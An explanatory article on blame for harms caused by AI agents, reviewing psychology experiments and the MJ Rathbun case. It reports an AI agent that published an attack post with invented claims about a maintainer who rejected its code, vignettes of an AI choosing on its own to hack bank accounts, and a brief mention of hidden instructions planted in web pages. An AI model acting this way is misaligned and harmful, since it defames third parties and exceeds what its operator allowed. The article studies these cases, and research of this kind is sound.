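# When AI agents acting for people cause harm: common bad outcomes and who is blamed

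## What does it mean for an AI to act on someone's behalf, and who can be blamed?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending, buying, deleting or driving, with limited human direction. Many current agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude; others steer cars. People and companies use agents to answer customers, sort inboxes, place orders and change files. When an agent's action hurts someone, the blame could fall on whoever asked for the task, the company that offered the service, the company that built the system, the system itself, or sometimes the injured person. The party people blame may not be the one they ought to blame, and a court may decide who has to pay without blaming anyone.

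*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of "agent", and companies emphasize different things. OpenAI describes "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes language models that direct their own steps and tool use. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, sets working tests instead of adding another definition. It includes a product only if it can work with little oversight, pursue a broad objective without step-by-step instructions, handle vague requests, and change something outside the conversation. The last test matters most for blame because, as Staufer, Feng and colleagues note, chatbots often do harm through a person who acts on their output, whereas agents can do harm directly.

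### An email drafted and an email sent

Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant to tell a supplier that a delivery came late again. The assistant writes a reply with a sneering line about the supplier's competence. In one version, it leaves the reply as a draft, and the manager presses "send". In the other, it sends the reply itself, and she finds out when the supplier answers. The supplier receives the same insult in both versions, but in the first the manager could have read it before sending it.

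The same product can act with or without a user's approval. In August 2026, Schoon's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* reported that Claude could send emails through its Gmail connection, which it previously could not do. One user quoted in TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply* remarked that "the hard part is the apology email it sends next". According to Anthropic's help page *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude can draft or send emails in Gmail, and by default it asks for approval before sending each one. In "Auto mode" it can send without asking, unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. On business plans, the account's owner decides whether staff may turn off approval requests.

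Many arrangements fall between an agent that drafts an email for the user and one that sends it unseen. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sort them by the user's role. A user acting as an operator makes the plans and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work and can take over at any point. A consultant gives feedback and preferences but may have no way to take control. An approver signs off on particular steps, and an observer only watches. They mainly argue that developers choose the level of autonomy, and that even a very capable agent can stop and ask before every action. If so, a missing check results from someone's decision rather than from the agent's capability.

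Developers have made that decision in different ways. Staufer and colleagues catalogued products as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that command-line coding tools asked for confirmation before editing files or running commands. Browser agents mostly asked only at risky moments, such as logging in or paying. Users of Perplexity's browser, Comet, could not easily step in once a task had begun. Some business agents start when an email arrives or a database entry changes, and nobody is present while they work.

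The user also leaves the agent to decide how to do the task. People using older software specify each operation, but with an agent, Cheong, Hua and colleagues write in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, the human specifies ends and the system chooses means. An agent asked to move an afternoon's meetings around a dentist's appointment, for example, looks through calendars, writes to the other people and proposes new times. Those people may rely on its messages even though the user didn't choose the wording.

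Using an AI agent resembles sending a human representative, which the law has old rules for. Apparent authority, for example, can bind a company to promises its representative seemed entitled to make. But an AI can act on someone's behalf in the everyday sense without being anyone's agent in law. A legal agent consents to act for somebody and owes that person loyalty, care, obedience and honest disclosure. Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents can fulfil none of these duties, partly because trainers, hosts and app developers shape an agent's behaviour along with the user.

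### The parties who might take the blame

The **user** is the person or organisation that gives the agent its task and that the agent acts for. The **deployer** is the company that offers the system to users or customers. The **developer** is the company that built the underlying model or system. A **third party** is someone affected by the action who is neither the agent's user nor its maker, like the insulted supplier.

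One company may fill two of these roles. Anthropic builds Claude and also offers it to the public, so it is both developer and deployer. Microsoft deployed the Bing chatbot, but OpenAI built the GPT-4 model underneath it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, use the Bing example to explain why their experiment on mock jurors has no separate developer. They reason that two corporations can settle by contract how to share the cost. That is reasonable for dividing the cost, but an outsider can't learn from the contract which company behaved badly.

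"User" can refer to different parties. It may mean a private person with an email assistant, or a furniture shop whose website chatbot answers customers on its behalf. In the second case the shop is both user and deployer, and the customer who types the questions is a third party. Most people would call the customer the user, though, and so would Feng and colleagues, who define the user as whoever issues the initial request, even if that is another AI. The European Commission's *Article 3*, part of the EU's AI Act, defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Under that definition the shop is a deployer and the private person is not. A finding that "users" get the blame may therefore concern a shop, its customer or somebody at home, depending on the definition the researchers used.

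The roles are sometimes hard to separate. Some platforms let a business assemble its own agent from templates. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product, in which the platform cannot foresee every use and the business cannot inspect the model. Outsiders can also interfere by hiding instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read.

In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI itself can be neither legally nor morally responsible. No legal system treats an AI as a legal person, and in their view an AI is not a moral agent because it cannot choose not to act as it does. Some philosophers fear that this leaves a "responsibility gap", meaning harms for which no person can fairly be held responsible. People may still blame the AI, and experiments can measure how often they do.

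Victims can also be blamed. In one scenario that Nguyen and colleagues gave their mock jurors, a scammer uses a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. A woman's own online videos made the cloning possible, and her husband failed to verify the call.

### Causing, answering, deserving blame and paying

Porter and colleagues, building on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, distinguish four senses of "responsible": causal responsibility, role-responsibility, moral responsibility and legal liability. The late-delivery email shows how one sense can apply without another.

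*Causal responsibility* is the broadest kind. Something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient to produce the harm. An AI system can be a cause in this sense, as a storm can. The manager's request also qualifies, and so may the model's training and the setting that let the email be sent without anyone seeing it first.

*Role-responsibility* means the tasks and duties that come with a position, which exist before anything goes wrong. The manager may have a duty to read what goes out in her name, and the deployer may have a duty to choose safe default settings. Porter and colleagues add that such a duty has to be achievable in practice. A duty to read every message is not achievable for someone who must approve hundreds an hour.

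*Moral responsibility* has two layers. A person has to answer for a harm if they caused it by a voluntary act and could reasonably have foreseen it; others may then fairly ask for their reasons. They deserve blame only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care people owe one another. The manager might have to explain why she turned approvals off but deserve no blame, because she had an excellent reason.

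*Legal liability* is the duty to pay for or repair harm, or to accept punishment for it. The most common route to liability in English-speaking legal systems is negligence. The injured party must show that the other party owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covers. Someone can also be liable without being at fault. Under vicarious liability, for example, an employer must pay for harm caused by an employee's wrongdoing.

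Blame is the judgment that someone did wrong and is at fault for a bad outcome. People can blame a party who doesn't deserve it and will never pay compensation.

### How people arrive at blame: the Path Model

In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) give a fairly detailed psychological account of how people come to blame someone, which they call the Path Model of Blame. They avoid the word "responsibility" as "hopelessly equivocal". They also distinguish blame from anger, which can be about something like the weather, and from calling an act wrong, which people can do without saying why. Blame is aimed at a person or group, and whoever voices it must be able to give grounds, which the model lists in order.

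1. **Something broke a norm.** The supplier received an insult, and business letters aren't supposed to contain one.
2. **Someone caused it.** If no person or group did, observers may be upset but have nobody to blame. The causer must also be eligible for moral judgment, which means that the norm applies to them and that they can understand it, remember it and adjust their behaviour to it.
3. **They did it intentionally, or they did not.** Here the path forks.
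4. **If intentionally, what were their reasons?** Good reasons can justify the act and leave little blame. Selfish or vengeful ones add to it.
5. **If unintentionally, should they have prevented it, and could they have?** The first half is obligation. The second is capacity, which covers both foreseeing the event and being physically able to stop it. Blame requires both halves.

The manager did not mean to insult anyone, so the questions in the fifth step apply to her. If she sends the draft herself, she clearly has the capacity to prevent the insult, because the text is on her screen. If the agent sends it, she could have prevented the insult only earlier, by wording the request better or keeping approvals on. The same questions then apply to the deployer, which chose the default, and the developer, which trained the model. If she had typed "be as nasty as you like", observers would have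 to reconsider whether she intended the insult and ask about her reasons.

Malle and colleagues report experiments in which people followed this order. Participants read about a bad event and could ask for any information they wanted. They asked first about causes, then about intention once they knew a person was behind the event, and then about reasons if the act was intentional. The pattern was less clear for unintentional events, where participants mixed questions about prevention with questions about background and other people's involvement. In a related task, where the experimenters offered pieces of information one by one, participants preferred the predicted kind even with two seconds to decide. People also took longer to revise their blame when they had to change their assumption about intent. Most people assume an accident when told that "Eric broke Monica's arm", and they revised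 their blame more slowly if the next fact was a motive than if it concerned prevention.

They concede that obligation has much less support, because most studies use stories in which the duty is beyond doubt. This makes the findings harder to apply to AI agents. A driver clearly must look out for pedestrians, but it is far less settled how closely people must supervise an AI assistant that was sold to them as a way to stop checking their inbox.

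Other psychologists doubt that the process is so orderly. Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, argues that a spontaneous bad impression can come first and lead people to interpret the evidence in favour of blame. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to Malle and colleagues, suggests that judgments of cause and blame may influence each other. On either view, someone who already dislikes AI companies might think the company did more to cause the harm. Malle and colleagues do allow for emotion and motive at each step. Their model is probably safer to use as a list of the grounds people look for and have to give for blame than as a record of their thinking.

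The steps also apply to harms that involve AI, up to a point. Nguyen and colleagues turned them into yes-or-no questions for 199 American participants, who also divided fault in percentages. The researchers then used the answers to rank the victim, user and deployer. A party that caused the harm unintentionally and had both a duty and an ability to prevent it ranked above one that had only one of the two. With the AI excluded from bearing fault, the higher-ranked party received at least as large a share as the lower-ranked one in 84% of pairs, against about 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. Parties with identical answers got shares within ten points of each other in only 37% of pairs, against 27% by chance. The steps therefore predict fairly well who gets more blame, but they are little help in predicting how much. The questions also served as an attention check on the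 story, so the agreement partly reflects what the researchers had written into it.

### Five ways it goes wrong

The most common bad outcomes share a structure. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses a simple version in its first experiment, where a user sets a harmless goal, the AI picks harmful means on its own, and money is lost. The table shows the usual arrangement for each outcome. "Chose" is shorthand for a computational process and is not a claim about whether the AI has a mind.

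| Outcome | Who set the goal | Who chose the means | Who could have checked first | Who was hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive message | The user, who asked for a reply | The agent, which picked the words | The user, if the product showed a draft; otherwise whoever turned approvals off, but only in advance | The recipient, and often the user's standing with them |
| Unapproved promise | The firm that had the chatbot answer its customers | The agent, which worded the offer | The firm, through testing and limits on what the chatbot may offer; the customer, by looking up the terms | The customer who relied on it, or the firm if it must keep the promise |
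| Financial loss | The user, who asked it to invest or buy | The agent, which picked the trade or purchase | The user, if payments need confirmation; the deployer, through spending limits | Usually the user |
| Deleted data | The user, who asked for a repair or a tidy-up | The agent, which picked the command | The user, if commands need confirmation; the deployer, through restricted permissions | The owner of the data and anyone who depends on it |
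| Dangerous driving | The passenger or owner, who picked the destination | The driving system, which picked the route and manoeuvres | A human driver, if there is one with time to react; the developer and deployer, through testing | Passengers and other people on the road |

The second and third columns hardly change from row to row. A person or firm wants something ordinary, and the system finds a bad way to get it. The fourth column, which covers capacity in the Path Model's sense, varies most. Capacity can change even within a single product when somebody switches a setting.

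## How do people divide blame between the user, the AI and the company?

For *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado gave people in Britain and the United States versions of a story in which a man asks an AI system to "generate money quickly" and it hacks hundreds of bank accounts. Across five studies, they changed who thought of the hacking, who carried it out and who else was involved. Participants rated each party separately from 0 to 100, so they could blame everyone heavily or nobody.

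### Whose idea was the hacking?

Participants read a short invented story in which Henry Brown has ordinary access to an AI that millions of people use. He doesn't mention banks or crime. The AI considers several ways of making money, decides on its own to break into accounts at Zonda National Bank, and costs the bank and its clients millions of dollars.

The 50 participants in Study 1 rated the AI's blame at 78 on average and Brown's at 45. They also saw the AI as more of a cause of the loss (80 against 42) and better able to foresee it (68 against 38). In their own explanations, they mentioned intent and foreseeability most often, followed by autonomy and norm-breaking.

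For Study 2, Carro and Lagnado wrote three versions. In the first, Brown asked the AI to "generate money quickly by infiltrating accounts at Zonda National Bank". This reversed the ratings, with about 87 points for Brown and 47 for the AI. In the second, he asked only for money and the AI came up with the hacking. He got about 50 points and the AI 74. In the third, Brown made no request but told the AI that he hoped to fund a political campaign. The AI concluded that money would increase its own influence and targeted the bank. He got 49 points and the AI 73.

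So the AI got no more blame for choosing its own goal than for choosing only the means. Blame depended on whose idea the hacking was. Brown's 49 points are harder to explain, because he only talked about his plans and it is hard to say what he should have done differently. Participants also disagreed widely about him. The standard deviation was 35 points on a 100-point scale, so many people blamed him heavily and many others hardly at all. Some may have picked the middle of the scale because they were unsure. The average near 50 therefore does not show that participants agreed he was half to blame.

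### The same crime with the roles swapped

In Study 3, the AI gives the instruction and Brown does the hacking. Comparing the blame ratings from this study with those from Study 2 helps separate the effect of what a party did from the effect of what kind of party it is. The table shows the average ratings.

| What happened | The human | The AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human orders the hacking and the AI carries it out | 87 | 47 |
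| The AI orders the hacking and the human carries it out | 87 | 57 |
| The human asks for money and the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI asks for money and the human decides to hack | 94 | 26 |

In every role, participants blamed a human more than an AI that did the same thing. A human who hacked on an AI's orders got 87 points of blame, while an AI that hacked on a human's orders got 47. For deciding alone to hack, a human got 94 and an AI 74, and for only asking for money, a human got 50 and an AI 26. In the original story, participants blamed the AI more than Brown because it had chosen the crime, but they blamed a human who chose it even more. Stuart and Kneer found something similar in a 2021 experiment that Carro and Lagnado cite, in which people blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same farming decision.

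Carro and Lagnado attribute the pattern to autonomy, because a human accomplice can refuse, whereas an AI under orders looks more like a tool. They compare their results with an experiment by Cheung and colleagues (2024) in which one human prompted another to do something harmful. Participants in that experiment generally saw the person who carried out the harm as its cause, but when an AI carried out Brown's order, participants saw Brown as the cause. The comparison is between separate studies, since none of Carro and Lagnado's five had a version with two humans.

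### A developer, and an AI in two parts

In these stories, only Brown, the AI and a bank with poor security could be blamed. Study 4 added the developer. Brown types his request and goes grocery shopping. In the version where he orders the hacking, the developer's own tests had shown that the system could identify banking infrastructure and suggest ways to attack it, but the developer released it anyway to stay ahead of competitors. In the version where the AI comes up with the hacking, the developer had not tested the system properly.

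When Brown, the user, ordered the bank hack, participants gave him 88 points for blame, the developer 78 and the AI 49. When the AI came up with the idea, they blamed the developer most, with 82 points, followed by the AI with 68 and Brown with 36. They also treated a developer that ignored a worrying test result much like one that never ran adequate tests, so a company would gain little in public opinion by testing less.

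Brown's blame fell from 50 points in Study 2 to 36, although he now had an extra failing. The developer in the story says users must watch the system continuously, and someone watching might have caught the hacking in time. In the Path Model's terms, Brown had at least some capacity to prevent the harm, but participants don't seem to have accepted that he had an obligation to. Adding the developer did not reliably reduce the AI's blame, however. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story changes how people judge the other humans but has little effect on how they judge the AI. They also see evidence against a responsibility gap in public opinion, because participants who treated the AI as a main cause still blamed the company behind it.

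Study 5 left out the developer and described the AI as two components. A language model interpreted Brown's request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool" with the necessary access retrieved passwords and moved the money. This made little difference when Brown had ordered the hacking. When he had only asked for money, his blame dropped from about 50 to 28, even though he had done exactly the same thing, while the language model got 70 and the tool 79. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over the components and have less left for the human, even though the ratings were on separate scales, so raising one didn't require lowering another.

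If that is right, a company could reduce the blame on its users, or on itself, just by explaining how many parts its product has. But the evidence for both drops is weaker than it looks. The ratings come from separate groups of people, with an average age of about 38 in Study 2 and 45 or 46 in the later two studies. The story in Study 2 also included Brown's explanation that he wanted money for a political campaign, which the later versions left out. Study 1 left it out too, and Brown's blame rating there was 45. Measured from 45, the drop is 9 points with the developer and 17 with the two components. The developer's effect on Brown's blame only just reached statistical significance in the original comparison, so the effect of splitting the AI is probably the safer finding.

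### Three kinds of control

To explain the ratings, Carro and Lagnado turn to Alicke's culpable control model. Alicke holds that people judge blame by how much personal control someone had over a harm, and he distinguishes three kinds:

- **Control over behaviour:** the person acted freely and on purpose, and was not compelled.
- **Causal control:** the act had a large effect on the outcome, for instance because it was enough to bring it about or came right before it.
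- **Control over the outcome:** the person wanted the consequences and foresaw them.

When Brown orders the hacking, he acts freely and wants the result. The AI has more causal control because it breaks in and moves the money, but his instruction seems to compel it. When the AI comes up with the hacking, participants can see the AI as having all three kinds of control. Brown still acts freely, but he doesn't want or expect a theft.

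The model fits these two cases well, and it also fits the role swap if people assume that a human has more freedom than an AI to disobey. It fits the results for the developer less well. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as less free once a developer's decisions partly explained its behaviour, but blame for the AI hardly changed. It also didn't rise when the AI chose its own goal as well as the means, which looks like a large increase in freedom. Carro and Lagnado did not measure perceived control, so the whole account is inferred from the pattern of ratings. Much of that pattern could also be explained more simply if people blame whoever decided to do the forbidden thing and expect more of humans.

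### Sharing a task with an AI

Brown leaves the AI to do the task on its own. Many people instead work through a task with an AI and make a decision together, and findings conflict on how people divide blame in those cases.

Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso (2025), in *Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems*, studied everyday decisions that a person and an AI make jointly. They varied whether the outcome was good or bad and whether each of their 321 participants took the view of the person involved or of an onlooker. Overall, participants tended to give the AI more of the responsibility. Some driving experiments suggest the same.

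*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite tendency. Its 1,801 participants read about a two-member team that handles loan applications at a bank. An internal audit finds that the team made a mistake, such as approving loans that clients couldn't repay, but gives no indication of which member was at fault. Half the participants read about a team of one human and one AI, and the other half read about a team of two humans. Participants then divided responsibility on a slider with one team member at each end.

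In the experiment with outside observers, the employee got about 65 out of 100 points of blame when the partner was an AI. With a human partner, the employee got 51 for a serious mistake and 54 for a minor one. Participants who imagined being the employee also took more blame when the partner was an AI. They took 59 points with an AI partner and 48 with a human one in one experiment, and 48 and 41 in another. An AI partner therefore raised the human's share of the blame, but not always to more than half.

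People may have accepted blame when they could have blamed the machine because they had nothing to lose by admitting a mistake at an imaginary bank. Someone whose job was at stake might set the slider differently, and Nyilasy and colleagues note that people sometimes delegate choices to escape responsibility.

Unlike Carro and Lagnado, Nyilasy and colleagues measured perceived autonomy. Participants considered the human much more autonomous than the AI, and this difference statistically accounted for a little under half of the shift in responsibility. The researchers did not vary autonomy on its own, so something else could be driving judgments of both autonomy and responsibility. Their explanation is that people expect an AI at work to operate within its instructions and expect a human colleague to question or overrule it.

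The stories differ in who chose the harmful means and who could review the work, which probably explains much of the conflict. In the bank-hacking story, participants know that the AI chose the crime and that nobody looked at its plan. In the lending story, they don't know who made the mistake, but they know that a human was working through the same applications. Without other information, they seem to assume that the human was in charge. Brailsford and colleagues' result fits this explanation less well, because a person who shares a decision with an AI can also question it. The explanation is plausible but still needs a direct test, because none of these experiments varied only the opportunity for review.

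### Organisations that let an AI decide

An older set of studies, *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), provides some evidence on review. Its 1,153 participants read about AI systems that made decisions for an organisation. In one vignette, a technology firm's AI rejects a job applicant. In others, a hospital's AI classes a patient with symptoms of a heart attack or kidney failure as non-critical, and after eight hours in the waiting room she either gets medication or dies. Participants rated the AI, its developer and its user from 0 to 6. The "user" was the firm or hospital that put the system into service, so the results are weak evidence about a private person using an assistant.

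Participants blamed developers and users heavily throughout. The developer's blame rose most when the AI gave a discriminatory reason, such as having classed Taylor as non-critical because she was a woman. The user's blame rose most when the patient died. Lima and colleagues suggest that people again assigned blame according to what each party controls. The developer can control how the system reaches and explains its decisions, while the hospital, as the user, decides whether to use it and what can happen to patients as a result.

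Participants had read much the same facts, but their blame varied with who they thought was supposed to be in control. In free-text answers, some wrote that humans should have been checking the AI's decisions, or that whoever operated it was responsible. They blamed the user about half a point more than other participants did, and the developer somewhat less. Those who stressed that people had programmed the system blamed the developer half a point more and the AI a full point less.

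People disagreed about whether the AI itself could be blamed. Some justified their rating by pointing to the AI's part in the decision, and they blamed it about as much as the developer and the user. Others said that nobody can blame software, and they gave it almost no blame. These attitudes predicted how much people blamed the AI far better than the harm or unfairness of the decision did, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because people wrote the comments to explain those same ratings. Even so, a middling average score for an AI can combine ratings from people who think it can be blamed and people who think it can't.

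People who emphasised the AI's role also blamed the developer slightly more than others did. Participants thought the AI had less of a duty than the developer or the user to make sure the decision was correct, so they could blame the AI for a bad decision and still expect people to prevent the next one.

Lima and colleagues also tried to change how autonomous the AI seemed by telling some participants that it had learned whom to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer. This barely changed how autonomous they thought it was. The ratings changed a great deal in the bank-hacking studies, where the stories varied what the AI did. Telling people how a system learned may affect their view of its autonomy less than showing them that it came up with a crime.

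### Does a human-like AI take more of the blame?

An AI with a name and a friendly manner might attract blame that would otherwise go to its makers. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested this in early 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Joo measured two kinds of "mind perception", psychologists' term for seeing mental abilities in something. One was the perception of agency, such as planning and making intentional decisions, and the other was the perception of experience, such as feeling emotions.

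In Joo's first study, 180 people read about AI failures based on real incidents, including photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. On average, they assigned 40% of the responsibility to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and 8% to the AI. People who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one. Because this was only a correlation, Joo then varied how human the AI seemed.

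In her second study, some participants read about an AI that decides which hospital staff get COVID-19 vaccines first. It was called Tay and described as a tall man of 30 who likes coffee, owns a dog and loves Star Wars. Others read about a nameless program that did the same job. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated Tay's fault at 3.0 and the nameless program's at 2.4. This time they rated each party separately, and the company's fault rose slightly instead of falling, from 5.6 with the nameless program to 6.0 with Tay, though the difference could be due to chance.

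In her third study, Joo again had participants assign responsibility in percentages, this time for an AI that shows violent videos to a three-year-old. They gave 10% to an AI called Tony, who plays the guitar, but 6% to an unnamed AI. The company's share was 29% when the AI was unnamed and 23% when it was Tony. Both differences were barely significant, in a one-sided test with 101 participants. The company's AI management team, which made the final decisions about which videos were safe, got about 30% in both cases.

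The evidence that people blame an AI more when it is human-like is fairly consistent, although the effect is small. The evidence that this reduces blame on the company is much weaker. When shares of blame must add up to 100, any increase in the AI's share has to reduce someone else's, and the company's blame did not fall when participants could rate it freely. Even when the AI was human-like, people blamed the company far more than the AI.

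A larger and more recent experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it. In it, 815 Americans read several pages about AI, 718 of them about either language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by how responsible each was for various harms.

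When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the human-like wording made little or no difference to the rankings. For language models alone, the data favoured no effect on the developer's rank but were inconclusive about the user and the AI. The other 97 participants read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they had a much worse opinion of AI's impact on society, but the evidence again favoured little or no change in how they ranked users and developers. Beliefs about who is responsible for AI may be more stable than general attitudes towards it, at least within a single session.

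Joo's results and those of Hou and colleagues can be reconciled because the studies changed different things. Joo gave the particular AI that caused the harm a name and a personality. Hou and colleagues changed the wording of general background reading and then asked about other cases. Reading the word "think" a dozen times does not necessarily lead someone to attribute a mind to a restaurant's chatbot. Wording may still matter in other settings. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) reports an effect of language that presents AI systems as agents.

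Whether people see a mind in an AI only partly explains how much they blame it. Nyilasy and colleagues found that perceived mind did not explain why people assign extra responsibility to a human who works with an AI. Among mock jurors, Nguyen and colleagues found only a weak link between perceived mind and blame for the AI. Blame appears to depend more on what people think the AI was free to do than on whether they think it has feelings.

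### Points, percentages and rankings

The AI got 8% of the responsibility in Joo's first study. When Carro and Lagnado included a developer, the AI got 68 points out of 100, the user 36 and the developer 82. As shares of the total, that is 37% for the AI, 19% for the user and 44% for the developer. The AI's share is closer to Joo's 8% than the raw score suggests, but it is still much higher, probably because the AI in Carro and Lagnado's study decided to commit a crime, whereas Joo's systems did things like mislabelling photos or putting high-status people first in line for vaccines.

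Measuring blame as a share of the total can also make it appear to shift away from the AI when the AI's rating has barely changed. Without a developer, participants gave Brown 50 points and the AI 74, or 40% and 60% of the total. When a developer was added, the AI's rating fell by only about five points, but its share fell to 37%, mainly because participants blamed the developer as well.

Percentages are closer to what a court needs when it divides damages between parties. Separate ratings are better for finding out whether people think several parties behaved badly. Rankings, which Hou and colleagues used without allowing ties, show only the order, so they can't distinguish a user who is almost as responsible as the developer from one who is barely responsible. In one of Hou and colleagues' examples, a small restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours, and "the user" could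 mean either the restaurant or the customer.

Nearly all these researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Most participants were English speakers in a few wealthy countries, and Joo notes that online samples tend to be comfortable with technology. None of the participants had suffered the harms they were judging, such as losing savings or waiting eight hours in an emergency room. Anger at a real loss could make people judge more harshly, and so could having to keep dealing with the company.

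The vignettes also give participants facts that are usually in dispute. Carro and Lagnado's participants read that the AI "took the initiative" and that Brown never asked it to commit a crime. After a real loss, the user may say that the agent ignored a clear instruction, and the company may reply that the instruction was vague. Anyone assigning blame must first work out from messages, settings and logs whose idea the harmful action was.

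## Who is blamed when an AI assistant sends an offensive message?

In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular charting tool for the programming language Python. Shambaugh had rejected code from the agent, as he explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of his four posts about the attack. Unlike participants in the bank-hacking studies, who knew whose idea the crime was, Shambaugh didn't know who ran the agent or whether that person had asked for the attack.

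### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers and connect them to email, messaging and other accounts. The person who set up and used the agent is usually called its operator. According to a statement Shambaugh published, the operator wanted an "autonomous scientific coder" that would find bugs in science-related projects, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator also told the agent to blog about its work, and kept up by reading the blog instead of getting messages from the agent.

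The rejected code made one operation 36% faster, according to Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), a post on the agent's site. Shambaugh turned it down because matplotlib accepts new code only if a human is involved and can show that they understand it. He later explained that he had also written up the task for beginners to learn on. The maintainers eventually decided that the improvement was too fragile to use anyway.

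The agent responded with a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It wrote that Shambaugh was insecure, felt threatened by AI and wanted to "protect his little fiefdom". It had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and the internet for personal information, and it presented invented details as facts. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported on his blog that the agent then linked to the post in the public discussion of its code. It later posted an apology but kept submitting code to other projects.

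The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, and called the project a "social experiment". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. They said they supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words. When the agent told them about a comment on its work, they usually answered something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent reported complaints about the post, they told it to "act more professional". They did not explain why they let it run for another six days.

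The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality, which OpenClaw calls the agent's "soul". It contained plain English instructions that described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included not "stand[ing] down" if it was right and not being an asshole. The agent could edit the file, and the operator said they didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

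Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without the operator's direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. His best evidence that the agent wrote it without direction is a record of its activity. The agent worked day and night for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in. However, nobody can verify the operator's account, and the operator could have sent the agent instructions at any time.

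The answer matters a great deal for blame. Shambaugh argues that it matters little, because in any of these cases personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace, and that is a reasonable view of the danger. But under the Path Model, an operator who ordered the attack acted on purpose and must justify it, while one who merely let the agent run deserves blame only for failing to prevent it. Even then, "you respond, dont ask me" is a poor defence, because it suggests that the operator had turned down chances the agent gave them to step in.

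### Whom people blamed

In his first post, Shambaugh wrote that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for it in theory, but that in practice nobody can find out whose computer it is running on. No company could switch the agent off. He told the unknown operator that he wasn't upset and invited them to write to him anonymously. Within a week he was calling for rules to make operators liable and agents traceable.

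Others objected to treating the agent as the culprit. In *The Scott Shambaugh Situation Clarifies How Dumb We Are Acting*, Schneider (2026), who works on databases, complained that the Wall Street Journal wrote "the bot apologized". He proposed a headline saying that a software engineer was responsible for bullying and had not yet apologised. In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, the physician and bioethicist Adam Schiavi warned of "responsibility laundering", in which people escape blame by saying that the system did it. Schiavi wants every agent that acts in public to have a publicly named owner who sets its limits and must answer for it even when it exceeds them.

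That last condition is stricter than the Path Model, which would excuse an owner who took sensible precautions. The condition makes more sense as a rule about who must answer for the harm and put it right than as a claim about who behaved badly. The Rathbun operator would probably have to answer for the harm and also be judged to have behaved badly.

Some people blamed the victim, Shambaugh. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly in places that linked to the agent's blog rather than to his account or the full discussion. This was his impression, not a count, but it fits the first steps of the Path Model. Readers who saw only the agent's post read about a different offence, in which a man had rejected good code out of prejudice.

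Shambaugh also quotes a comment in which the agent argued against blaming its operator. The operator had not told it to stop arguing with maintainers until after the attack, and the agent claimed that a boss who objects afterwards bears less responsibility than one who "preaches restraint beforehand". Under the Path Model, the boss who gave the warning should bear less responsibility, because a warning is at least an attempt at prevention. Shambaugh thought the comment seemed confused.

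The developers of the underlying models received little blame, perhaps because the operator had switched between models from several companies and it was unclear which company to criticise. Shambaugh did point out that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack if someone asked for one on their own websites.

It was also unclear whether any person had properly apologised, although the agent had. Shambaugh described the operator's apology as half-hearted, and Sysdig's *The incredibly strange behavior of MJ Rathbun* denied that the statement was an apology. Shambaugh contrasted this with a second mishap, in which the news site Ars Technica covered the attack in an article containing quotations from him that an AI had made up. The reporter apologised and took responsibility, the site published a statement, and angry readers knew whom to blame.

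### Unwanted messages from other agents

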